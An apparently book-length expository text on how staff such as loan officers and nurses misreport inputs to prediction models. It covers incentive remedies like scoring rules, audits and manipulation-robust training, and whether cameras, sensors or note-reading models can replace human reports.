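Repeated edits are visible only if the system keeps every version of an entry. At the European bank, the official record of the €4,000 loan showed a customer with debts of €10,000 and an acceptable rating. Even a complete log won't reveal an officer who works out the necessary figures beforehand and enters them once. Berg and colleagues found more defaults among the loans of officers who had recently used the rating system heavily, even after allowing for the number of ratings per loan. They suggest that these officers had learned through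 practice which changes would work.

Checking both the average rating and how closely ratings track the outcome is more informative than checking either alone. If every loan officer adds one point to every borrower's rating, the average rises by a point but the ranking stays the same, so a refitted model can correct for it. If officers raise only the borrowers who would otherwise be rejected, the average may rise only slightly, but the link with the outcome weakens because weak borrowers now share a rating with stronger ones. If officers stop paying attention and give ratings almost at random, the link weakens while the average may not move at all. The Swiss ratings were closest to the first pattern, and the ratings from American officers paid by loan volume were closest to the last.

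These signs are much more useful for detecting a problem in a group than for identifying a dishonest report. At the European bank in 2008, customers at the cut-off had a 12.2% default rate if their officer had requested more than two ratings. The other 88% or so did not default within the year, and some of their officers had probably just corrected a mistake.

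## Keeping reports truthful

In the earlier ward example, nurses flagged 30% of the patients who went on to deteriorate and 5% of the others. A flag multiplied the odds of deterioration by 6, which raised a 10% risk to 40%. Suppose nurses then learn that a flag brings a doctor sooner. They still flag 30% of the patients who deteriorate, but they now flag 20% of the others. A flag now multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a flagged patient's true risk is about 14%, while the old model still gives 40%. The table covers 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, ignoring any deteriorations that doctors prevent.

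| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 45 | 180 |
| Risk with a flag | 40% | 14% |
| Risk without a flag | 7.6% | 8.9% |

Retraining on the new records corrects the model's percentages, but it cannot recover which of the 210 flagged patients the nurses were really worried about. If doctors have time for 75 visits, the original flags lead them to 30 of the 100 patients who will deteriorate, while choosing 75 of the 210 at random finds about 11. Even after retraining, the flag reduces the model's squared error by only 7% as much as it used to.

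Retraining also changes nurses' incentives. If the ward sends a doctor to any patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, flagging a patient at 10% no longer raises the prediction enough to bring one. Nurses may then stop making false flags, in which case the next retraining restores the flag's weight and the temptation returns. Or they may add a second false entry to push the prediction above 20%.

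### What survives when interests differ

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the observation falls in. The more the two parties' interests differ, the fewer ranges there can be.

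Suppose a nurse reports a patient's urgency, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The hospital wants its response to match the urgency, but the nurse always wants a response 10 points stronger. If the hospital believed every report, the nurse would add 10. If the hospital expected this and subtracted 10, the nurse would add 20, and so on, so exact numbers cannot stay informative.

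Reports can stay truthful if they are limited to two words. Suppose "low" means 0 to 30 and "high" means 30 to 100, and the hospital responds with the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A nurse whose patient is at 25 wants a response of 35. Exaggerating by answering "high" would bring a response of 65, which is further from 35 than 15 is, so the nurse honestly answers "low".

The largest number of levels, N, that can survive in this example satisfies

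2N(N − 1)b < 100,

where b is the gap between what the nurse and the hospital want. A gap of 2 points allows five levels, a gap of 5 allows three and a gap of 10 allows two. At 25 or more, the report carries no information at all. A ward with a large gap would therefore learn no more from a 100-point worry scale than from a yes/no box.

Real nurses are probably more honest than this, since many people dislike lying even when it would help them. Some reports can also be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models where people can withhold verifiable information but cannot lie about it. A borrower's payslip is closer to verifiable information, while "looks wrong" is closer to cheap talk. Where a lender can demand documents, it should mainly worry about what the officer leaves out.

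### Paying for accurate forecasts

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is *proper* if an honest forecast brings the highest expected payment. Suppose a bank asks a loan officer for the chance r that a borrower will repay, and pays

€10 × (1 − (r − x)²),

where x is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. If the officer's real estimate is p, reporting r instead lowers the expected payment by €10 × (r − p)². Honesty is the best policy for an officer who cares only about this payment.

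Suppose the bank lends whenever the forecast is at least 80%, and the officer earns a €5 bonus on each loan. An officer who believes the chance is 70% loses 10 cents by reporting 80% but gains the €5 bonus. To deter that lie, the bank would have to multiply the accuracy payment by more than 50. Even then, an officer who believes the chance is 79% would lose only about 5 cents by reporting 80%.

Boutilier shows in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that the payment to an expert with an interest in the decision must include a proper score and subtract whatever the expert gains from the decision the forecast brings about. For the loan officer, this means cancelling the €5 bonus. But the bank can't subtract a gain it doesn't know about, such as the pleasure of helping a friend. Boutilier shows that even partial knowledge of the expert's interests limits how far the expert will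 misreport. Strong incentives matter most near the decision boundary, because a small exaggeration far from it, such as from 30% to 35%, doesn't change whether the applicant gets a loan.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee undistorted decisions when the forecasters have their own stake. Their example is a city that spends money on flood barriers in proportion to the average risk its experts report. Some of the experts might have ties to a construction company, and others might own property that the barriers would devalue. The best available scheme keeps the worst distortion to roughly

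(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n).

Here γ is the experts' total stake in the decision, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the reported risk, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, and making the decision twice as responsive quadruples it. Adding experts helps only if they don't bring more self-interest. Ten experts with equal stakes have ten times the total stake of one, which cancels the benefit of ten opinions.

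Scoring rules also need an outcome to score, and a bank never sees one for the loans it refuses. If it pays officers nothing for forecasts on those loans, even an officer with no bonus has a reason to push the forecast for every application over 80%. If the bank instead pays a flat €9 for each refusal, the officer would rather see a borrower with an 85% chance of repaying refused, because an honest forecast for that borrower has an expected payment of about €8.70.

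The bank could approve one in 50 of the applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random, and multiply the accuracy payment for those forecasts by 50. The officer's expected payment would then depend only on the forecast's accuracy. However, a single forecast could cost the bank €500, on top of any loss on the loan. Accuracy pay has a worse fault on the ward, where a nurse loses money for a false alarm if a doctor responds to a correct flag and prevents the deterioration.

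### When the reporter and the model share a goal

A nurse who wants only an accurate score can still have a reason to misreport. Many models use *penalised regression*, which penalises large or numerous weights and so shrinks some weights or drops items altogether. This often improves predictions for new cases, but *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) shows that it can also leave the person answering the questions better off misreporting.

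Suppose confusion adds 6 percentage points to a patient's risk, while sweating, grey skin and restlessness add 3 points each. All four are rare. The penalty drops the three smaller items and leaves confusion at 6. If a patient is sweating, grey and restless but not confused, the true risk is 9 points higher than usual, but the model adds nothing. A nurse who falsely ticks "confused" cuts the error from 9 points to 3.

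In Eliaz and Spiegler's set-up, which has equal numbers of past cases for every combination of answers, ordinary regression without a penalty gives people no reason to lie. With the penalty, honesty is still best for people who have no idea whether an item raises or lowers the outcome, but nurses know that confusion is a bad sign. If people expect every item to have the same kind of effect, honesty is safe only when their yes and no answers are fairly evenly balanced.

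Their earlier paper, *The Model Selection Curse* (2018), finds a subtler problem with a single item. The answer matters only if the model keeps the item, which it does when the item's effect in past data looks large, perhaps partly by luck. The weight may therefore be exaggerated in the cases where the answer matters, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. This can make lying worthwhile, even in a large sample, if the random errors in the data are lopsided, but never if they are symmetric.

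Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show how often people misreport for this reason, but the risk is easy to reduce. A hospital can exempt nurses' items from the penalty and accept noisier weights, or replace the three small signs with a count of how many are present, which the penalty is less likely to drop. Pay and punishment would be the wrong response to a nurse who misreports to make up for a gap in the model.

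### Giving an item less weight than the data support

When people do exaggerate for their own purposes, the weight that best fits the data may be too large. Suppose patients' true severity has a variance of 1, and nurses exaggerate more when the model gives their ratings more weight. Some exaggerate much more than others. With w for the weight,

rating = severity + w × G,

where G is a nurse's readiness to exaggerate compared with the average nurse's, and has a variance of 2. The model predicts severity by multiplying the rating by w, so its mean squared error is

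(1 − w)² + 2w⁴.

| Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1.00, which fits honest ratings | 2.00 |
| 0.59, where repeated refitting settles | 0.41 |
| 0.50, the best weight to commit to | 0.38 |
| 0, ignoring the ratings | 1.00 |

The weight that fits honest ratings perfectly produces more error than ignoring the ratings. Refitting after each change moves the weight from 1.00 to 0.33, 0.82, 0.43 and 0.73 before it settles near 0.59. It doesn't settle at 0.50 because nurses rate more honestly at that weight, so the next regression gives 0.67. Moving to 0.67 would cut the error to 0.33 while nurses kept rating as before, but the error would rise to 0.51 once they responded to the new weight.

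Frankel and Kartik make a general version of this argument in *Improving Information*. The best policy to commit to puts less weight on the reports than the policy that repeated refitting settles on, even though the data it produces seem to justify more weight. A hospital or a government can commit to such a policy. Competing lenders tend to settle on whatever weights fit the data afterwards, because a lender that deliberately used less information would risk losing good customers to a rival that used it all.

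### The experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested models that anticipate manipulation. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid everyone the same, which showed people's natural behaviour. In others it paid for one kind of behaviour, such as sending texts, which showed how easily people could change it. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

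The team then built two kinds of model to infer characteristics such as income and intelligence from phone use. They fitted the standard kind to natural behaviour and the other kind to the behaviour they expected once people responded to that model's weights. For income, the second kind's weight on texts sent was 73% smaller than the standard model's, but its weight on outgoing calls was only 13% smaller because calls are harder to manipulate.

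Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Only some participants saw the formula, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table gives the root mean squared error of the payments across all characteristics.

| | Standard models | Models that anticipate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
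| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Revealing the formula raised the standard models' error by 23%. Revealing it and switching to models that anticipated manipulation raised the error by only 9.3%. With the formula shown, these models had 11% less error than the standard ones. For income alone, the improvement was 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the experiment tested the method on weak predictors.

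The team simulated two simpler responses. Repeated retraining came close to the new method after about four rounds and then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than no retraining. Leaving out the most easily manipulated behaviours discarded useful information and sometimes made predictions worse.

The experiment tested people whom an algorithm scored on their own behaviour, not staff reporting on others. Making 50 extra calls takes time and money, whereas a nurse can tick a false box in a second and is deterred mainly by conscience and the chance of getting caught. A hospital would have to estimate for itself how well these deterrents work. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), cites some evidence on reports about other people. Hussam and colleagues found that people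 distorted such reports in favour of friends and family when they believed the reports would decide who got grants.

A hospital could ask nurses which items their colleagues could most easily exaggerate, and the nurses' answers would give a rough estimate. Björkegren and colleagues similarly asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The predictions correlated only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing that use. In simulations, models based on the predictions still did much better than the standard model at predicting one characteristic and about as well at predicting another.

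### Changing who reports and who checks

An organisation can also reduce the reporter's personal stake in the answer. A bank can stop paying officers by loan volume, though it would lose some of the extra lending that such pay brings in. On a ward, a nurse from another team could fill in the form, but that nurse hasn't spent the shift with the patient and will miss some of what the form was meant to capture. It may be better to let the bedside nurse report and have someone else check a sample of the reports.

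The value of a second rater depends on that person's interests. Suppose an honest flag multiplies the odds by 6, but the first nurse's inflated flags multiply them by only 1.5. If the second nurse has no reason to inflate and the two judge independently, two flags multiply the odds by 9 and raise a 10% risk to 50%. If the second nurse inflates just as much, two flags multiply the odds by only 2.25 and raise the risk to 20%. The hospital pays for twice as many ratings in both cases. Colleagues who rate each other's patients may also learn to agree.

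Random audits need less staff time, but penalties based on them are hard to set. Suppose a false flag saves a nurse ten minutes. If the hospital audits 5% of flags and recognises half of the false ones, only one false flag in 40 brings a penalty. To deter the nurse, that penalty would have to outweigh 400 minutes of saved time. If auditors also wrongly reject a tenth of honest flags, one honest flag in 200 brings the same penalty, and nurses may stop reporting faint but real worries. It is safer to use audits to measure how reliable flags are and adjust their weight. Each audit has to happen within minutes of the flag, since nobody can check the next morning whether a patient looked grey at 3 a.m.

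Checking a single case can be enough to reward an honest report. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a regulator that asks a drug company what share of patients a drug helps, then tests the drug on one patient. One patient is far too few to estimate the share, but a payment that depends on the result can still give the company the highest expected payment for reporting its true estimate. A hospital could similarly ask a nurse what share of their flags a colleague would confirm, then have a colleague check one at random. Under the same squared-error rule as the loan officer's, with a maximum payment of €10, a nurse who believes the share is 40% expects €7.60 for reporting 40% and €5.10 for reporting 90%. This works only if the answer has no other consequences for the nurse. If doctors respond more slowly to the nurse's flags after a low figure, the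 nurse again has a reason to report a higher one.

Edit logs are even cheaper. A bank that keeps them can base the score on the first version of an entry and accept later corrections only with a document or a reason. This slows honest corrections, and the log still doesn't reveal manipulation by officers who work out their figures before entering them.

Checking reports can damage trust in honest ones. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, an experiment on markets that inform managers' decisions, managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. Similarly, doctors whose hospital warns them about false flags may start ignoring real ones. The hospital should correct the flag's weight in the model so that each doctor doesn't have to decide how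 much to discount it.

### Changing what a false report can gain

Hiding the model's weights makes it harder to know which answer to change. In Kenya, when participants couldn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. But people can guess a question's purpose without seeing a formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), another early version of the Kenyan study, cites research by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. Staff who enter hundreds of cases can also learn the weights from experience, as the loan officers at the European bank seem to have done.

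Secrecy may also conflict with the right to an explanation. For certain automated decisions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles the people affected, such as borrowers or patients, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The staff who fill in the form don't have this right, but a bank's officers will soon learn anything it explains to borrowers. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff which inputs the model uses without giving them a calculator that shows how each answer changes the score. Knowing the inputs also helps staff avoid counting the same fact twice. The organisation should still choose weights that would work tolerably well if everyone knew them.

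Removing sharp cut-offs reduces the gain from a small lie. If a ward sends a doctor only when a patient's predicted risk reaches 20%, a nurse who exaggerates enough to raise the score from 19% to 21% gets the patient a visit. If the ward instead shortens the wait gradually, from 60 minutes at 10% risk to 20 minutes at 30%, the same lie saves only 4 minutes. But nurses whose patients are nowhere near 20% now have a small reason to exaggerate too, so the ward replaces a few large distortions with many small ones. Some decisions can't be made gradual, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed.

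Staff also need a legitimate way to disagree with the score. An override gives them one, but the form can help by separating what the nurse saw from what the nurse wants. Alongside "patient looks wrong", it could have a second box, "I would like a doctor to come sooner". If all 135 extra false flags in the example at the start of this section became requests instead, a flag would again multiply the odds by 6, and the hospital could separately measure how often a request comes before a deterioration. Doctors would have 135 requests to sort through, but they were already answering these as false flags. If nobody responds to the second box, nurses will go back to ticking the first.

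## Deciding whether sensors and note-reading models can replace the human report

Using a camera saves nurses' time and avoids the risk that they will exaggerate a patient's condition. If the camera records what the nurse would have reported, the hospital can stop asking the nurse and no longer has to work to keep the answers truthful. The decision depends on how much the nurse's report still adds once the model has the new data, and that can fall faster than one might expect.

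In the earlier example of operating times, measured in units of ten minutes, what only the surgeon knew had a variance of 4 and the surgeon's report had an error variance of 4. The report removed 2.0 of the 4. Suppose the hospital now adds a program that reads letters from other hospitals and finds most of the old operations that leave scar tissue. It captures 3 of the 4, so only 1 remains private. In general, a report removes V²/(V + E) of the variance, where V is the private variance and E is the error variance. The surgeon's errors are as large as before, so the report now removes only

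1²/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

| Information added to the model | Private variance left unexplained | Typical error from private factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 20 minutes |
| Surgeon's report | 2.0 | 14 minutes |
| Letters | 1.0 | 10 minutes |
| Both | 0.8 | 9 minutes |

Although the program captured only three-quarters of the surgeon's private information, it reduced the report's value by nine-tenths. A study that compared the report with the old model would still estimate the report's value at 2.0.

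Before dropping the question, the hospital could change it to ask surgeons only for what the letters leave out. Their errors might then be smaller. If their error variance fell to 1, the report would remove 0.5. Even a perfect report could remove no more than 1.0.

### Overlap between human and AI information

Amin and colleagues model where the overlap comes from by treating information as a large pool of separate, equally informative cues. The person and the AI system each have some of the cues, and the *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. They prove that this share stays roughly constant as the system improves, provided the system picks up new cues at random from the same accessible data. The share can change if the system gets access to new data, for example from new sensors, or if people start paying attention to different things.

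The nurse's report can still become redundant when the overlap coefficient is constant, because the coefficient measures overlap as a share of the AI system's cues, not the nurse's. Suppose there are 100 cues and a nurse has 20 of them. The hospital's records contain 60, including 12 of the nurse's. A camera would add another 10, including 6 more of the nurse's.

| AI system | Cues it uses | Overlap coefficient | Cues only the nurse has | Value of the nurse's overall impression, in cues |
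|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses half the records | 30 | 0.20 | 14 | 10.4 |
| Uses all the records | 60 | 0.20 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Uses the records and the camera | 70 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.3 |

A better model of the same records can reduce the number of cues that only the nurse has from 14 to 8, but only new data can reduce it further, to 2.

The last column applies the paper's formula to what the nurse adds to the AI system. If the nurse has h cues, the system has a, and it shares a fraction s of the nurse's, then an overall impression is worth as much as

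(1 − s)² / (1/h − s²/a)

new cues. This is less than the number of cues only the nurse has, because an overall impression blends them with cues the system already has. A nurse who reported only the exclusive cues would add all 2 of them in the last row instead of 0.3. As sensors improve, it therefore becomes more important to ask for specific observations and not for a general opinion.

Real cues differ in value and are rarely independent. New sensors are also unlikely to pick up cues at random, since engineers tend to build them to detect what staff already look for. The cues that only the nurse notices may therefore disappear faster than they do in the model.

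Amin and colleagues conclude that AI systems will eventually do better alone than with people, if the systems keep improving and people keep double-counting evidence the system has already used. That conclusion applies when a person makes the final decision. A formula fitted to past cases accounts for the overlap, so a structured input remains useful as long as the person has any cue the system lacks and can report it with reasonable effort.

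### Faces

Doctors often start judging a patient's health as soon as the patient walks in. FaceAge is a neural network that estimates age from a photograph of the face, on the theory that people who look older than they are tend to be in worse health. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*, a 2025 account from the hospital group that developed it, the developers trained the network on 58,851 photographs of presumably healthy people, then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients, who looked about five years older than they were. Patients with older-looking faces tended to die sooner, even after adjusting for age, sex and type of cancer.

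The team also asked ten clinicians and researchers to predict from 100 photographs how long patients receiving palliative radiotherapy would live. Their predictions were only slightly better than a coin flip, even when they knew the patient's age and cancer status, but improved significantly when they also saw the FaceAge estimate. *How a Simple Photo Can Help Predict Survival in Cancer Patients* (Fricker, 2025) reports that the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.80. An AUC of 0.74 is far better than a coin flip, so the two accounts may use different measures.

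The experiment tested what FaceAge adds to a clinician's judgment, so it doesn't show what a hospital would lose by relying on FaceAge and no longer asking clinicians. The participants also never met the patients, so they lacked most of the private information a clinician would normally have, such as a weak handshake or a slow walk from the waiting room.

A later study, *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* (Lee, Haugg and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the right comparison. It followed patients aged 60 or older who had radiotherapy for early-stage lung cancer. Its main regression covered 626 patients, of whom 283 died. It included FaceAge, real age and a clinician's rating called *performance status*, which runs from 0 (fully active) to 4 (confined to a bed or chair).

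| Variable | Effect on the rate of death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real age, per ten years | × 1.04 | 0.85 to 1.27 |
| FaceAge, per ten years | × 1.39 | 1.13 to 1.71 |
| Performance status of 2 or worse | × 2.43 | 1.90 to 3.10 |

With FaceAge in the model, the patient's real age no longer had a clear effect, but the clinician's rating did. A poor rating went with the same increase in risk as looking about 27 years older. This makes sense if clinicians base the rating partly on what patients say they can do at home, since a photograph doesn't show whether someone can climb the stairs.

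The hazard ratio for performance status stayed between 2.39 and 2.46 in all five versions of the regression, including some that reduced FaceAge to a yes/no variable. That suggests little overlap between the information in the rating and in the photograph. But every version used the photograph in some form, and comparing them with one that didn't would be a better test. A hazard ratio also doesn't show how much the rating improves predictions, and 95% of the patients were white, so the results may not hold for other groups.

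Photographs may also contain information that no clinician has. Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos* describes a 2026 study of 2,279 patients who were each photographed at two separate courses of radiotherapy. Patients whose faces aged faster between the photographs had worse survival, and the relationship was strongest when the photographs were at least two years apart. A doctor who first meets a patient at the second course has not seen how the patient looked at the first.

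### Copying the judge or predicting the outcome

A sensor can reproduce human judgement without predicting anything useful. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied bail decisions using 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's mugshot alone whether the judge would order detention. It had an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender. Judges detained defendants in the top quarter of the mugshot algorithm's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

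Judges are supposed to base detention on risk, so the researchers checked whether the face predicted rearrest strongly enough to justify its influence on judges' decisions. The detention rate was 7.0 points higher when the face-based prediction was 10 points higher, and 6.1 points higher when the predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher. Judges were therefore treating 10 points on the face scale as 11.4 points of extra risk, but among the defendants they released, the rearrest rate was only 6.1 points higher.

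So faces were related to rearrest, but judges seem to have given them nearly twice the weight they should have. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to justify the judges' reaction. Even the 6.1 points may be too high, since police may also be quicker to arrest people because of how they look.

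A camera trained to imitate a court's judges would consistently repeat their mistake. Similarly, a hospital camera trained to predict which patients nurses flag might match the nurses almost perfectly, including their habit of flagging, say, patients who complain a lot. Developers should therefore train the sensor on outcomes, and evaluate both the sensor and the nurses by how well they predict those outcomes.

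The study also supports the idea that much of what people call intuition rests on visible cues. The algorithm still predicted judges' decisions after the researchers allowed for age, gender, skin colour, attractiveness and other people's guesses about what the judge would do. To find out what it had detected, they altered synthetic faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention and asked people to describe the difference. People said, among other things, that some faces looked better groomed and some looked fuller. Other people then rated real mugshots for these features, and judges had been more likely to release the defendants who had them.

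A hospital could use the same procedure to improve its form. If a camera detects something in patients' faces that predicts deterioration, staff could learn to name it and then rate it on wards without cameras.

### Movement, sound and activity in intensive care

Intensive care units are a good place to test *ambient sensing*, the continuous automatic recording of a setting, because patients stay in one room and already have many monitors. In *Wearable sensors in patient acuity assessment in critical care*, Sena, Mostafiz and colleagues (2024) put motion sensors on the wrists of 87 patients and used models to try to identify those who were unstable, meaning they needed treatment such as a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure. They tested the models on 27 of the patients.

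| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Demographic and clinical records | 0.51 |
| Wrist movement | 0.62 |
| Wrist movement and demographics | 0.62 |
| All of these | 0.73 |

The records included several assessments that depend on staff, such as a score for the risk of pressure sores and whether the patient was delirious. Without the sensor, the model had an AUC of 0.51, even though it had each patient's blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level. This suggests that it failed to learn from 60 patients, not that the records were useless, so the large gain from adding the sensor may be misleading. The last two rows also suggest that the records were useful, because adding them to movement and demographics raised the AUC by 0.11. Sena and colleagues did not separate the staff's assessments from the vital signs, so we can't tell which of them the sensor could replace.

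The sensor may have detected treatment as well as illness. Patients on ventilators are often sedated and hardly move, and the study counted anyone on a ventilator as unstable. So a lack of wrist movement could identify these patients without adding anything staff didn't already know.

In *Risk Stratification for ICU Delirium using Pervasive Ambient Sensing Information*, Zhang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2026) used only sound and light levels to predict delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness. They recorded 309 patients' rooms for up to a week. The best model used sound and had an AUC of 0.80 in the 62 patients kept for testing. That was the highest result from several networks and ten prediction periods, so it would probably be lower in new patients. High noise levels during the day predicted delirium, perhaps because noise disturbs patients or because sicker patients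 have more alarms and staff around them.

This study didn't compare the sensors with medical records or nurses' opinions. It also depended on human reports, because the researchers used bedside assessments to identify delirium. Those assessments are often missing, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which nurses completed them for as few as 38% of admissions. A hospital could use sound sensors to help decide whom to assess, but if it stopped the assessments, it couldn't check whether the sensors were still right.

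Some room sensors detect illness partly by recording how staff react to it. *Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU)* (2024) used cameras that record depth rather than ordinary images, and found that patients' condition was less stable when more people were in the room. *Clinician and Visitor Activity Patterns in an Intensive Care Unit Room* describes a system that counts clinicians and visitors separately, and explores whether the counts are related to delirium. When six clinicians are standing around a bed, someone has already noticed that the patient is ill. A model that uses such counts therefore still depends on people's judgement, even though nobody has filled in a form. The same is true of CONCERN, which infers worry from nurses' charting.

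Treatment records have the same limitation. The intensive care model in *DT-ICU* (2026) relied mainly on procedure data, and without that data it missed many high-risk patients. The model was partly learning from doctors' decisions about who needed a procedure. If doctors began waiting for the model's prediction before deciding, it would lose much of its evidence.

Sound meters and wrist sensors are crude compared with a *multimodal model*, which can take video, sound, text and measurements together. The AI agent in *TRACER* (2026) answers multiple-choice questions about intensive care patients. It can make up to 25 tool calls, including requests for a vision model to examine a minute of video from each camera in the room. In one comparison, the agent gets no patient data, which measures how many answers it can guess from general knowledge. A hospital testing such a system against its nurses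 should include the same comparison, then measure whether the nurses' answers improve predictions that already use the video. The older sensor studies probably underestimate how much of a nurse's visual information a current model could capture.

### Notes that people have already written

A model that reads notes replaces the form, but someone still has to notice a change and write it down. In 2023, researchers at NYU Langone Health introduced NYUTron, a language model trained on clinical notes to predict outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission. Current general-purpose models can read the same notes. If a nurse has written "not himself today", the model can use that remark, so ticking a worry box for the same reason adds little.

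Notes will not contain every worry, however. In the earlier example, nurses flagged 75 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 75 deteriorated. Suppose the notes mention the nurse's concern for 50 of the 75, including 20 of the 30 who deteriorated. A model that reads only the notes can't tell the other 25 flagged patients from the unflagged ones, so it gives all 950 a risk of 8.4%. A model that also had the nurse's checkbox would give those 25 a risk of 40%. The hospital can estimate how many such patients it has by collecting both flags and notes for a while. It should count each note only from the time it was written, since a nurse may tick a box at 10 a.m. but not write the note until the end of the shift.

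### Conversations

Speech recording can capture things nobody writes down. Ambient note-taking software records a consultation and drafts the note, so a patient's passing remark about chest pain can reach the model even if the doctor forgets it. A multimodal model given the recording could also detect whether a patient who says "I'm fine" sounds cheerful or breathless, which a transcript doesn't show. Neither system will detect a patient's grey skin if the nurse who notices it doesn't mention it.

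Automatic notes could also make an existing signal disappear. When people write notes, they choose what to include, and that choice is informative. Suppose families express some worry about 500 of the 1,000 patients, and 60 of those patients deteriorate. Doctors record the worry for only 75 of the 500, when they think the family has good reason, and 30 of the 75 deteriorate. A model trained on these notes would associate a note about a worried family with a 40% risk.

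The hospital then introduces software that records the family's worry in all 500 notes. The true risk for these patients is 12%, but the old model gives them 40%. As with automatic charting, refitting the model corrects the percentage, but the new notes don't show which 75 families the doctors took most seriously. In this case, better recording makes a structured human input more necessary. The hospital could recover some of the missing information by letting doctors mark the most important sentence in each draft with one click.

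Job interviews offer stronger evidence that a machine can take over collecting observations. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel. A firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The main comparison covered the 53,660 applicants assigned directly to a human or an AI. AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire.

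Here, a machine collected the information and people combined it. Sawyer's and later reviews favour the reverse, in which people observe and a formula combines their observations. The result shows that a conversation can produce useful information without a human interviewer, but not whether the recruiters judged better than a formula could have with the same interviews.

*Better Together* (2025) tested what an AI interview adds to a résumé. Some recruiters saw the résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw a report from an AI interview. Those with the report chose candidates with lower résumé scores but stronger skills according to the AI interview, so the report gave them information they weren't getting from the résumé. Some of what looks like a recruiter's private information may therefore be what an applicant would tell any competent interviewer. A firm could check whether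 recruiters know anything beyond that by asking them for a few ratings after the interview and adding those ratings to a model that already has the transcript.

### What sensors are likely to miss

The case for replacing human reports is strongest for signs that anyone in the room could see or hear, such as mottled skin, slurred speech or restlessness. A camera can monitor for these signs all night, while a nurse sees the patient for only a few minutes at a time. These signs are also the easiest to define on a form, so a form's best-designed questions may be the first that staff no longer need to answer.

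Other information is harder to record. A nurse can feel that a patient's skin is clammy or smell an infected wound, but cameras and microphones can't detect either. Someone could build a sensor for each, but a hospital is unlikely to install one for everything a nurse might touch or smell. Nurses also create information by acting, such as when they ask a patient to sit up, notice how much effort it takes and decide what to ask next. An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions too, but it can't physically support the patient.

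Some observations depend on the observer's relationship with the person. A nurse who has looked after a patient for months knows when the patient is unusually quiet. A system with months of recordings might learn this too, but most wards have no such recordings. Some people will also tell a trusted person things they would never say into a microphone. A victim of domestic abuse may tell a police officer about threats only after the officer has switched off the camera. Even a recorder that works perfectly could therefore reduce the information that reaches the model.

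People also know about events elsewhere. A loan officer might hear at a football match that a borrower's largest customer is about to close. No sensor in the branch would detect this, and a program that reads local news might detect it only the following week. Such facts resemble the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Finally, many places will have no recording. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement*, the protocol for a study with cameras in intensive care rooms, describes a touchscreen that lets staff, patients and families stop the recording. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review covering hospitals and aged care, found that researchers had tested automated video alerts only in small pilots. Some of these systems protected privacy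 by showing the patient as a stick figure or a blurred silhouette. These images can show someone climbing out of bed, but a stick figure doesn't show skin colour, so a nurse's observation of it remains useful.

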